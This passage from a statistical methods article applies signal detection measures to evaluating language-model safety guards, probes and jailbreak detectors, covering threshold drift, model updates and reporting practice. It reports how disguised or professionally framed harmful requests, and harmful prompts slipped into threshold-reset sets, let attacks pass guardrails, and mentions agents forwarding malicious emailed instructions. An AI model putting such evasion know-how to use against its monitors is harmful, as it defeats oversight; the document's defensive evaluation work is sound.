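MTK was less sensitive when it had to separate attacks from real users' prompts, which is the comparison that matters in use, so this is not a clear case of criterion drift. With Llama-2 and the Dolly threshold, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of the attacks in each family while flagging about 5% of Dolly prompts. After the researchers reset the threshold on real users' prompts, the false-alarm rate was 5.4%, but MTK caught only 57.0% of the attacks. If all the scores had moved together, the reset would have brought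 detection back to about 96%. The attacks were the same in both tests, but real users' prompts scored closer to them than Dolly prompts did. With Llama-3, detection fell from 93.3% to 74.2%.

Detection also varied widely between families, which the averages don't show. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUC of 0.942 for one family but detected only 11.4% of it at the reset threshold. Two normal distributions with equal variance and the same AUC would give a d′ of 2.2 and a hit rate of about 72% at 5% false alarms. When the false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, detection rose from 11.4% to 100%.

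Such a jump means that the family's scores were bunched just below the threshold. An AUC of 0.942 implies that, on average, an attack in the family scored below 5.8% of the harmless prompts. A filter that is allowed to flag only about 5% of harmless prompts needs a threshold above that point, so it misses nearly the whole family. The attacks in this family were all variations on one request, which could explain the bunching, but the researchers found much the same detection rate (11.2%) when they applied the same method to 850 different requests.

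A slightly lower threshold would fix this gap, but it would not help where the detector ranks a family badly. For the same family, a probe on Llama-3 had an AUC of 0.586, little better than guessing, and caught none of its attacks. Reporting both the AUC and the hit rate for each family distinguishes the two problems. At a stricter limit of 1% false alarms, none of the four internal detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, although average AUCs reached 0.962.

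Changing the reference prompts can also change the scores themselves. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's malicious reference prompts with ones that resembled the missed attack family, then reset the threshold. On Llama-3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of the family from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average for the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. Adding examples of a missed attack is therefore a safe fix only if the tester rechecks all the other families.

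Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, report a case much closer to pure drift. They trained probes on one language model and adapted them to another without new labels. With thresholds set for 5% false alarms on one dataset's harmless prompts, the adapted probes flagged 31% of XSTest's safe prompts, and probes trained directly on the target model flagged 27%. Yet both kinds of probe ranked XSTest's prompts very well, with AUCs of about 0.97 and 0.98.

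Resetting the threshold on half of the safe prompts brought the false-alarm rate on the other half back to about 5%. At that rate, the adapted probes caught 81.1% of the unsafe prompts and the directly trained probes caught 86.0%. A reset would restore the false-alarm rate even for random scores, so the hit rate is the informative figure. Another type of adapted probe caught only 50.7% of the unsafe prompts.

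### An old threshold on an updated model

Scores can drift even when the prompts stay the same. A probe takes a language model's internal activations as input, so updating the model changes that input. Shire and Kim froze probes and their thresholds, then ran the same prompts through the original models and later versions of them.

The largest change came from replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with the version trained to follow instructions:

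| | Before the update | After the update | After resetting the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 1.0% | 15.1% | about 1% |
| Hit rate | 39.6% | 79.1% | 35.1% |
| AUC | 0.917 | 0.911 | 0.911 |

Calculated from these rates, c fell from about 1.3 to 0.1. Balanced accuracy rose from 69% to 82%, even though the filter flagged fifteen times as many harmless prompts as intended. At the intended false-alarm rate of 1%, the hit rate was 4.5 points lower than before the update, so sensitivity fell slightly, but nearly all of the change was drift.

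An update can also shift the scores the other way. Between two instruction-trained versions of the same model, the hit rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5% and false alarms fell almost to zero, while the AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. This kind of drift is more dangerous because users see fewer wrongful blocks and so have no reason to complain.

Across 18 tests, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and at least halved in one, but the AUC never changed by more than 0.006. In 22 cases, the false-alarm rate changed by more than half. A model that allowed only for a shift in the scores predicted the change well in nine of these cases, and one that also allowed for a change in their spread did so in 17.

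Shire and Kim also tested ways to detect drift without new labels. They kept a set of harmless prompts, compared the mean and spread of their scores before and after an update, and estimated the new false-alarm rate from these. This check caught 91.8% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved, and cleared 89.8% of the others. A check based on the AUC caught 1.9%. A general statistical test for any change in the scores caught 96.6%, but cleared only 54.3% of the others.

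*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applied the general approach to live traffic and detected a change in the scores in 86.8% of 800 test cases. Such an alarm doesn't show whether the criterion or the sensitivity has changed, so it is a reason to run the diagnosis.

The prompts used to reset a threshold must be harmless. With 1,000 of them and a 1% false-positive target, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest score. When Shire and Kim added ten high-scoring harmful prompts to the set, the threshold rose so far that the probes caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. A team that resets its threshold on unchecked traffic could cause the same failure by accident.

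### When the scores really do move closer

*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studies a classifier that scores requests using a language model's attention, the mechanism that weighs parts of a text against one another. The classifier scored 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each in plain form and in disguise. The disguise cut the AUC from 0.936 to 0.803, equivalent to a fall in d′ from about 2.2 to 1.2.

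According to their published effects, the disguise lowered the average score of harmful requests by about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1 and raised that of harmless ones by about 0.03. The curves moved towards each other, so no new threshold could undo the loss. A check on harmless prompts alone would have missed it, because the filter's threshold gave 5.7% false alarms, close to the intended 5%. But the filter stopped only 35 of the 100 disguised harmful requests. In a wider set of tests that included paraphrase and translation, Luo and colleagues found that thresholds usually became unreliable before the ranking did.

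A classifier may also lack the relevant sensitivity from the start. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested a guardrail meant to stop AI agents from passing on malicious instructions by email. It flags replies that share too much wording with earlier messages. Xiao compared 19 replies that passed on working malicious instructions with 192 legitimate ones, many of which quoted or reused text at the user's request.

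| Threshold | Harmful replies caught | Legitimate replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 11 of 19 | 70 of 192 |
| Reset on other legitimate replies | 1 of 19 | 15 of 192 |

The reset threshold had flagged none of the 192 legitimate replies used to choose it, but it flagged 15 when the request templates and message formats changed. For replies from a second model, the number rose from 0 to 69. Correcting this apparent criterion drift would achieve little, because the guardrail poorly separates harmful replies from legitimate ones. The default threshold gives a d′ of only about 0.5, and at the reset threshold the guardrail flagged a smaller share of harmful replies than of legitimate ones. The AUC was 0.64, and 0.41 in an earlier experiment. All of these figures are rough, since there were 19 harmful replies. The guardrail is weak because authorised quotation shares as much wording with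 its source as a copied attack does, and an attack can keep working after a model rewords it.

Xiao also found that the guardrail's published code estimated false-alarm rates by interpolating between points on the ROC curve. For one version, the published rate at the default threshold was 50%, while a direct count of flagged items gave 1.5%. An error like this could lead any tester to the wrong diagnosis, so testers should always count flagged items directly.

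### A fall that the data cannot explain

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested Qwen3Guard-8B on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study, most of which put harmful requests in a professional setting. Accuracy was 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones. The drop has been reported as one from 85.3% to 33.8%, but 85.3% is Young's figure for all 1,445 prompts, including the new ones.

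The difference in base rate explains almost none of the fall in accuracy. About 62% of the public prompts were harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones (135 of 145). Young's totals imply that the guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and wrongly flagged about 8% of the harmless ones. At those rates, its accuracy on the new prompts would still have been about 90%.

The hit rate must therefore have fallen sharply. An accuracy of 33.8% means 49 correct answers out of 145. At most ten of these were for harmless prompts, so the guard caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 harmful prompts, or 29% to 36%.

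The reported results don't show whether this was drift or lost sensitivity, because Young doesn't give the guard's false-alarm rate on the new prompts, and only ten of them were harmless. If the guard passed all ten, its hit rate was 29%. At that hit rate, if d′ had stayed at its public value of about 2.7, the false-alarm rate would be below 0.1%, and the guard would be expected to pass all ten. If the false-alarm rate had instead stayed at 8%, d′ would have fallen to about 0.9, and the guard would still pass all ten more than 40% of the time. A few hundred harmless prompts in the same professional style, with the guard's graded scores, would distinguish drift from lost sensitivity.

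Young suggests that the public prompts may have been in the guard's training data, but acknowledges that the study can't prove it. Young also recommends judging guards by how little their accuracy falls on new prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did best by that measure, going from 56.2% to 49.7%. But over the whole test it caught 49.9% of harmful prompts and flagged 34.3% of harmless ones, a d′ of about 0.4, so it had very little sensitivity to lose.

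## How many items to test and what to report

Young's new prompts included only ten harmless ones, and Xiao's test had only 19 harmful replies, too few in both cases to measure d′ well. The number of items a tester needs depends on how small the standard error of d′ has to be. About 95% of the time, the measured d′ falls within two standard errors of the value that an endless supply of similar items would give.

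### The standard error of d′

For single items, Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, write out the usual approximation, which dates from 1967:

variance of d′ = H(1 − H) / (N₁ × φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F) / (N₂ × φ(z(F))²)

N₁ is the number of harmful items, N₂ is the number of harmless ones, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve, which Excel gives as NORMDIST(z,0,1,FALSE). The standard error is the square root of the variance.

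For pairs, where p is the accuracy and n the number of pairs, the derivation in Christensen (2023), in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*, leads to:

variance of d′ = 2p(1 − p) / (n × φ(z(p))²)

Take a classifier with a d′ of 1.5 and no bias, tested on 200 harmful and 200 harmless items. Scored singly, H is 0.773 and F is 0.227. Each term of the first formula comes to 0.0097, so the variance is 0.0193 and the standard error is 0.14. If the tester uses the same 400 items once each in 200 independent pairs, the expected accuracy is 85.6%, the variance is 0.0239 and the standard error is 0.15. Pairs therefore bring no automatic gain in precision, and they do worse as the classifier gets better:

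| True d′ | Standard error, 200 + 200 single items | Standard error, 200 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

With a d′ of 3, the classifier gets 98% of the pairs right, so the estimate depends on only three or four errors. McKee, Klein and Teller (1985) described a related problem in vision research in *Statistical properties of forced-choice psychometric functions*. They found that forced-choice estimates of the weakest visible stimulus were about twice as variable as yes/no estimates.

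Pairs look better if the tester counts judgements instead of items. Two hundred single judgements, on 100 harmful and 100 harmless items, give a standard error of 0.20, compared with 0.15 for 200 judgements of pairs. This difference matters when people do the judging and their time is the main limit. But a language model needs about as much compute to read a pair as to read two single items.

The standard error of c is half that of d′ when the items are independent, so it is 0.07 in the single-item example. Both standard errors are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so halving them takes four times as many items.

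### When the approximation fails

In *The sampling distribution of d'*, Miller (1996) checked the single-item formula by listing every possible test result and its probability. The usual 95% interval, d′ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, was quite accurate with more than 50 to 100 items of each kind and a d′ of up to 2.5.

Beyond that range, the formula can be far off. With 32 items of each kind and a true d′ of 4, it gives a standard error of 0.69, but the exact value is 0.35. The exact value is smaller only because many results are stuck at the highest d′ the test allows, so it doesn't mean the test is more accurate. Suero and colleagues compared three methods in simulated tests with 20 to 80 items of each kind, and recommend Miller's.

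Miller also found that when two groups judge different numbers of items, the comparison can favour the group that judged fewer. In simulations where everyone had the same true d′ of 2.56, one group judged 20 items of each kind and the other judged 80. The group with fewer items scored significantly better in 8.8% of the experiments, when chance alone should have produced 2.5%. A tester should therefore give every classifier the same number of items.

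For pairs, Christensen warns against symmetric intervals for d′ when accuracy is near 100%. A safer method is to find the exact 95% interval for accuracy and convert both ends to d′. For x correct answers out of n, the Excel formulas for the two ends are BETAINV(0.025,x,n-x+1) and BETAINV(0.975,x+1,n-x). With 98 pairs right out of 100, d′ is 2.9 and the interval runs from 2.1 to 4.0. With all 100 right, the interval starts at 2.5 and has no upper end.

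### Items that belong together

Both formulas require the items to be independent, but in safety tests they often aren't. If 200 harmful prompts are really 50 requests in four wordings each, a classifier that misses one wording will probably miss the others. With a correlation of 0.5 between wordings, the 200 prompts provide about as much information as 80 independent ones.

Resampling, also called bootstrapping, deals with this:

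1. Decide which items belong together, such as the two halves of a matched pair or all the wordings of one request.
2. Draw groups at random from the test set, putting each one back after drawing it, until there are as many as in the original set. Some groups will appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Calculate d′ and c on the drawn set, with the log-linear correction.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times or more. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

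In a matched-pair test, each draw should take a whole pair, even when the classifier scored the items singly, because matched scores are correlated. In the example with a d′ of 1.5, a correlation of 0.2 between the verdicts on the two halves of a pair would lower the standard error of d′ from 0.14 to 0.12 and raise that of c from 0.07 to 0.08. Showing each pair in both orders gives 400 answers but still only 200 pairs, so the two answers for each pair should be drawn together.

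Resampling by source estimates how much a result might vary on new sources. OLMo-2-7B's d′, for example, varied widely among Hu's seven benchmarks. Drawing items within each benchmark would give a narrow interval for the average d′, but that interval would be little guide to d′ on an eighth benchmark. Drawing whole benchmarks gives a much wider interval that better reflects the uncertainty about new data, although seven sources are too few to estimate it accurately. Papers should also report the results for each source.

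### Comparing two classifiers

When two classifiers take the same test, the same items are usually hard for both. If the sample includes many hard items by chance, both values of d′ will be low, but the difference between them will be less affected. To get an interval for that difference, the tester calculates both values of d′ on every resampled set, subtracts one from the other, and takes the interval of the results.

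Suppose that two classifiers' d′ estimates each have a standard error of 0.14. If the classifiers are tested on separate sets of items, the difference between the estimates has a standard error of 0.20. If they are tested on the same items and the estimates have a correlation of 0.6, that standard error falls to 0.125. A difference of 0.3 would then be significant at the 5% level, but it wouldn't be with separate sets. The two classifiers' 95% confidence intervals would overlap in both cases, so overlap is a poor test of whether the classifiers differ.

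Hu's comparison of gpt-5.4-mini and Qwen2.5-32B used about 700 items of each kind. The formula above gives a standard error of about 0.09 for each d′, and the two values differ by 0.09. Readers would need the item-by-item answers to tell whether that difference is more than chance.

### Why a 1% false-alarm rate needs thousands of harmless items

A filter that flags 1% of harmless items will flag about two out of 200. If the tester saw no false alarms in 200 items, the true rate could still be as high as 1.8%. The table shows how slowly the uncertainty shrinks as the number of harmless items grows, when exactly 1% of them are flagged. A classifier with a d′ of 2 has a hit rate of 37% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and the last column gives its hit rates at the two ends of the false-alarm interval.

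| Harmless items | False alarms | 95% interval for F | Hit rate at each end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 0.1% to 3.6% | 15% to 58% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.8% | 28% to 46% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 0.7% to 1.3% | 33% to 41% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 34% to 40% |

Two hundred harmless items are too few to reliably estimate the hit rate at 1% false alarms, because 1% of 200 is only two items. XSTest's 250 safe prompts are also too few to support a claim about a 1% rate.

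A strict threshold also makes the estimate of d′ less certain. For the classifier with a d′ of 1.5, moving the threshold from the midpoint to 1% false alarms doubles the standard error, from 0.14 to about 0.28, because the estimate then depends on only two or three false alarms. Using 2,000 harmless items with the same 200 harmful ones lowers the standard error to 0.13. Harmless items are usually easier to collect, so a test with more harmless than harmful items is often the better choice.

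### What evaluations put first

Three practices are common, and they can rank the same classifiers differently.

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, rank 14 guards by recall, the hit rate. They argue that missing harmful content is riskier than flagging safe content. The test set has 43,393 harmful and 35,938 harmless prompts. Qwen Guard ranks first, with a recall of 84%.

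The paper has no column of false-alarm rates, but they follow from its precision, recall and class sizes. Here are seven of the guards, with F, d′ and c calculated in that way:

| Guard | Rank by recall | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard 4B | 1 | 0.840 | 0.460 | 1.09 | −0.45 |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 2 | 0.773 | 0.312 | 1.24 | −0.13 |
| WildGuard 7B | 3 | 0.738 | 0.332 | 1.07 | −0.10 |
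| Granite Guardian 8B | 5 | 0.688 | 0.251 | 1.16 | +0.09 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 11 | 0.455 | 0.119 | 1.07 | +0.65 |
| Llama Guard 12B | 12 | 0.333 | 0.110 | 0.80 | +0.83 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard 20B | 13 | 0.249 | 0.072 | 0.78 | +1.07 |

ShieldGemma ranks eleventh and WildGuard third, yet they have the same d′. Qwen Guard ranks first largely because it flags so many prompts, including 46% of the harmless ones. If 1% of a service's prompts were harmful, fewer than one in fifty of Qwen Guard's flags would be correct. Harsh and colleagues call the guards with low recall dangerously conservative. That fairly describes ShieldGemma's threshold, but Llama Guard and GPT-OSS Safeguard are also less sensitive on this data, which a lower threshold wouldn't fix.

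Harsh and colleagues counted Qwen Guard's disputed cases as unsafe. Counting them as safe would cut recall from 84% to 47% and drop the guard from first place to tenth, but it would also cut false alarms from 46% to 7%. The two settings imply a z-ROC slope of about 0.8 and have the same d_a of 1.2. The argument that misses are worse than false alarms supports choosing a low threshold, but not preferring one guard over another when the thresholds can be adjusted.

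The standard errors are only about 0.01 because there are so many prompts, but they don't account for a weakness in where the prompts come from. All the harmless prompts come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text, while the harmful ones come from four sources. Within RealToxicityPrompts alone, d′ is 0.95 for Qwen Guard, 1.10 for Nemotron Safety, 0.86 for WildGuard and 0.87 for ShieldGemma, so WildGuard and ShieldGemma are still nearly tied.

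Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* uses F1 as its headline number. The case for F1 is that, unlike recall, it falls when a guard raises more false alarms. Artificial Analysis made the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, whose own guards were among those tested, but says it did the analysis independently.

F1 depends on the base rate of harmful prompts. Artificial Analysis averages F1 over WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest with equal weight, but about 7% of ToxicChat's prompts are toxic, while 44% of XSTest's are unsafe. A classifier that caught 80% of harmful prompts and flagged 5% of harmless ones on both would have an F1 of 0.65 on ToxicChat and 0.86 on XSTest. F1 also doesn't show which kind of error a guard makes, so Artificial Analysis charts recall against specificity (1 − F) too. It advises readers to favour specificity for consumer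 chat and recall for uses such as child safety.

The third practice is to fix the false-alarm rate and compare hit rates, as Chegini and colleagues and Shire and Kim did. All the classifiers then place the same burden on ordinary users, and none gains an advantage from a low threshold. This method requires graded scores and a large pool of harmless items. It doesn't show how a classifier performs at its default threshold, and a threshold that gives a 1% false-alarm rate on one pool may give a very different rate on another.

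Some evaluations report only a miss rate. In *SoK*, a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks (prompts written to get round safety training), Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) complain that testers often overlook harmless prompts that guardrails wrongly flag. They pair the false-positive rate with the share of attacks that pass the guardrail. One minus that share is the hit rate, so d′ and c can be calculated from the two rates. The attack success rate, which they also use, can't replace that share because it also falls when the language model itself refuses.

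For a deployed filter, hit rate at a stated false-alarm rate is the best of the three headline measures, provided the report also gives H and F at the shipped threshold. Recall alone is the worst, because a guard can raise it by flagging more items, without getting better at telling harmful items from safe ones.

### What to report

For every test:

- Raw counts of each outcome. Readers can then recalculate everything, use another correction, and catch mistakes.
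- The items, or a list that identifies them. Later classifiers need the same test for a fair comparison.
- The labels and the rule behind them. Harsh and colleagues labelled most of their prompts by cutting an automatic toxicity score at 0.5. Moving the cut from 0.3 to 0.7 raises Qwen Guard's recall from 71% to 92%, with no change in its verdicts.
- The full prompts. Artificial Analysis printed the policy it wrote for ShieldGemma, so readers can see that it is broader than the four categories the guard advertises.
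- The exact model version. Harsh and colleagues list DynaGuard at 8 billion parameters in one place and name the 4-billion version in another, so it is unclear which one they tested.
- Intervals, with the unit of resampling. Otherwise a reader can't tell a real difference from luck.

For single items:

- H and F for each data source. Pooled rates can hide a source on which the classifier fails.
- d′, or d_a if the slope is clearly different from 1. In 11 sets of data on human vision, *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* found that average d′ was 29% to 36% higher than d_a, and the gap was larger for people with strict criteria.
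- c. It shows whether moving the threshold could help.
- The threshold and the data that set it. A threshold chosen on the test items themselves will look better than it is.
- Hit rate at a stated false-alarm rate. This lets readers compare classifiers that ship with different thresholds.
- Precision at the expected base rate. It tells the people who review the flags how many will be false.

For pairs:

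- How the tester made them. Matched pairs give a higher d′ than random ones for the same classifier.
- Accuracy in each order. Position bias is invisible in the average.
- The rule for ties and inconsistent answers. It can change d′ more than a new classifier would.
- The conversion used, including whether it divides by √2.
- A warning that the result says nothing about a deployed threshold. A classifier can order every pair correctly and still pass every harmful item.

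### A model report

ExampleGuard is an invented guard that can read one prompt or two. A short report on it might run as follows.

We tested ExampleGuard 1.2 on 1,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts. Two people labelled each one, and a third settled disagreements. We used the classifier's default prompt, which the appendix contains in full, and a threshold of 0.62, which flagged 1% of 3,000 other harmless prompts from the chat logs. The item list and all scores are public.

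| | Chat logs | Prompts written for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 260 of 500 (52%) | 310 of 500 (62%) |
| False alarms | 44 of 4,000 (1.1%) | 50 of 1,000 (5.0%) |
| d′ (95% interval) | 2.34 (2.18 to 2.49) | 1.95 (1.77 to 2.12) |
| c (95% interval) | +1.12 (1.04 to 1.20) | +0.67 (0.58 to 0.75) |
| Hit rate, threshold reset to 1% false alarms | 50% | 35% |

The prompts are unrelated to one another, so we treated each as a separate observation when computing the intervals. The z-ROC slopes were 0.98 and 1.03, both close to 1, so we report d′. If 1% of prompts in traffic like the chat logs are harmful, 32% of flagged prompts will be harmful.

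We also made 200 new matched pairs by editing harmful prompts until they were harmless. We showed ExampleGuard each pair in both orders and did not let it answer "tie". It picked the harmful prompt in 188 pairs when that prompt came first and in 170 when it came second. After correcting for position bias and dividing by √2, we get a d′ of 1.8 (1.5 to 2.1, resampling by pair). We cannot tell from this result how often ExampleGuard would flag either prompt at its threshold.

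Those few lines show that on the written prompts, ExampleGuard flags more readily and is also less sensitive. Resetting the threshold would remove the extra false alarms but also lose nearly half the hits, so anyone who expects such prompts needs a better classifier.

### Recovering d′ and c from precision and recall

Most papers report less than that, but precision, recall and the two class sizes are enough. In the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, for example, ShieldGemma has a recall of 0.4549 and a precision of 0.8220.

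1. Multiply recall by the number of harmful items to get the hits: 0.4549 × 43,393 = 19,739.
2. Divide the hits by precision to get all the flags: 19,739 / 0.8220 = 24,013.
3. Subtract the hits to get the false alarms: 24,013 − 19,739 = 4,274.
4. Divide by the number of harmless items: F = 4,274 / 35,938 = 0.119.
5. Apply the usual formulas. z(H) is −0.11 and z(F) is −1.18, so d′ is 1.07 and c is +0.65.

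If a paper gives F1 and recall (R) but not precision (P), readers can calculate precision as F1 × R / (2R − F1). If it gives accuracy (A), precision and recall but not the class sizes, they can calculate the share of harmful items as (1 − A) / (1 − R + R(1 − P)/P). For ShieldGemma, the second formula gives 54.7%, which matches the published share.

The result should be checked against the paper's other figures. Harsh and colleagues include a chart of outcomes that, for every guard except Qwen Guard, shows more false alarms than the precision figures imply. For ShieldGemma, the chart puts F at 26% instead of 12%, which would lower d′ to about 0.5. The published accuracy and the separate results for RealToxicityPrompts agree with 12%, so the chart is probably wrong, but only raw counts could settle it.

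The values in the same paper's "ROC-AUC" column equal balanced accuracy at one threshold. Converting them to d_a as if they were areas under a full curve would underestimate d_a.

Rounding matters most when precision is close to 100%. Suppose a paper reports 50% recall and 99% precision on equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. The true precision could be anywhere from 98.5% to 99.5%, so F could be anywhere from 0.25% (d′ of 2.8) to 0.76% (d′ of 2.4).
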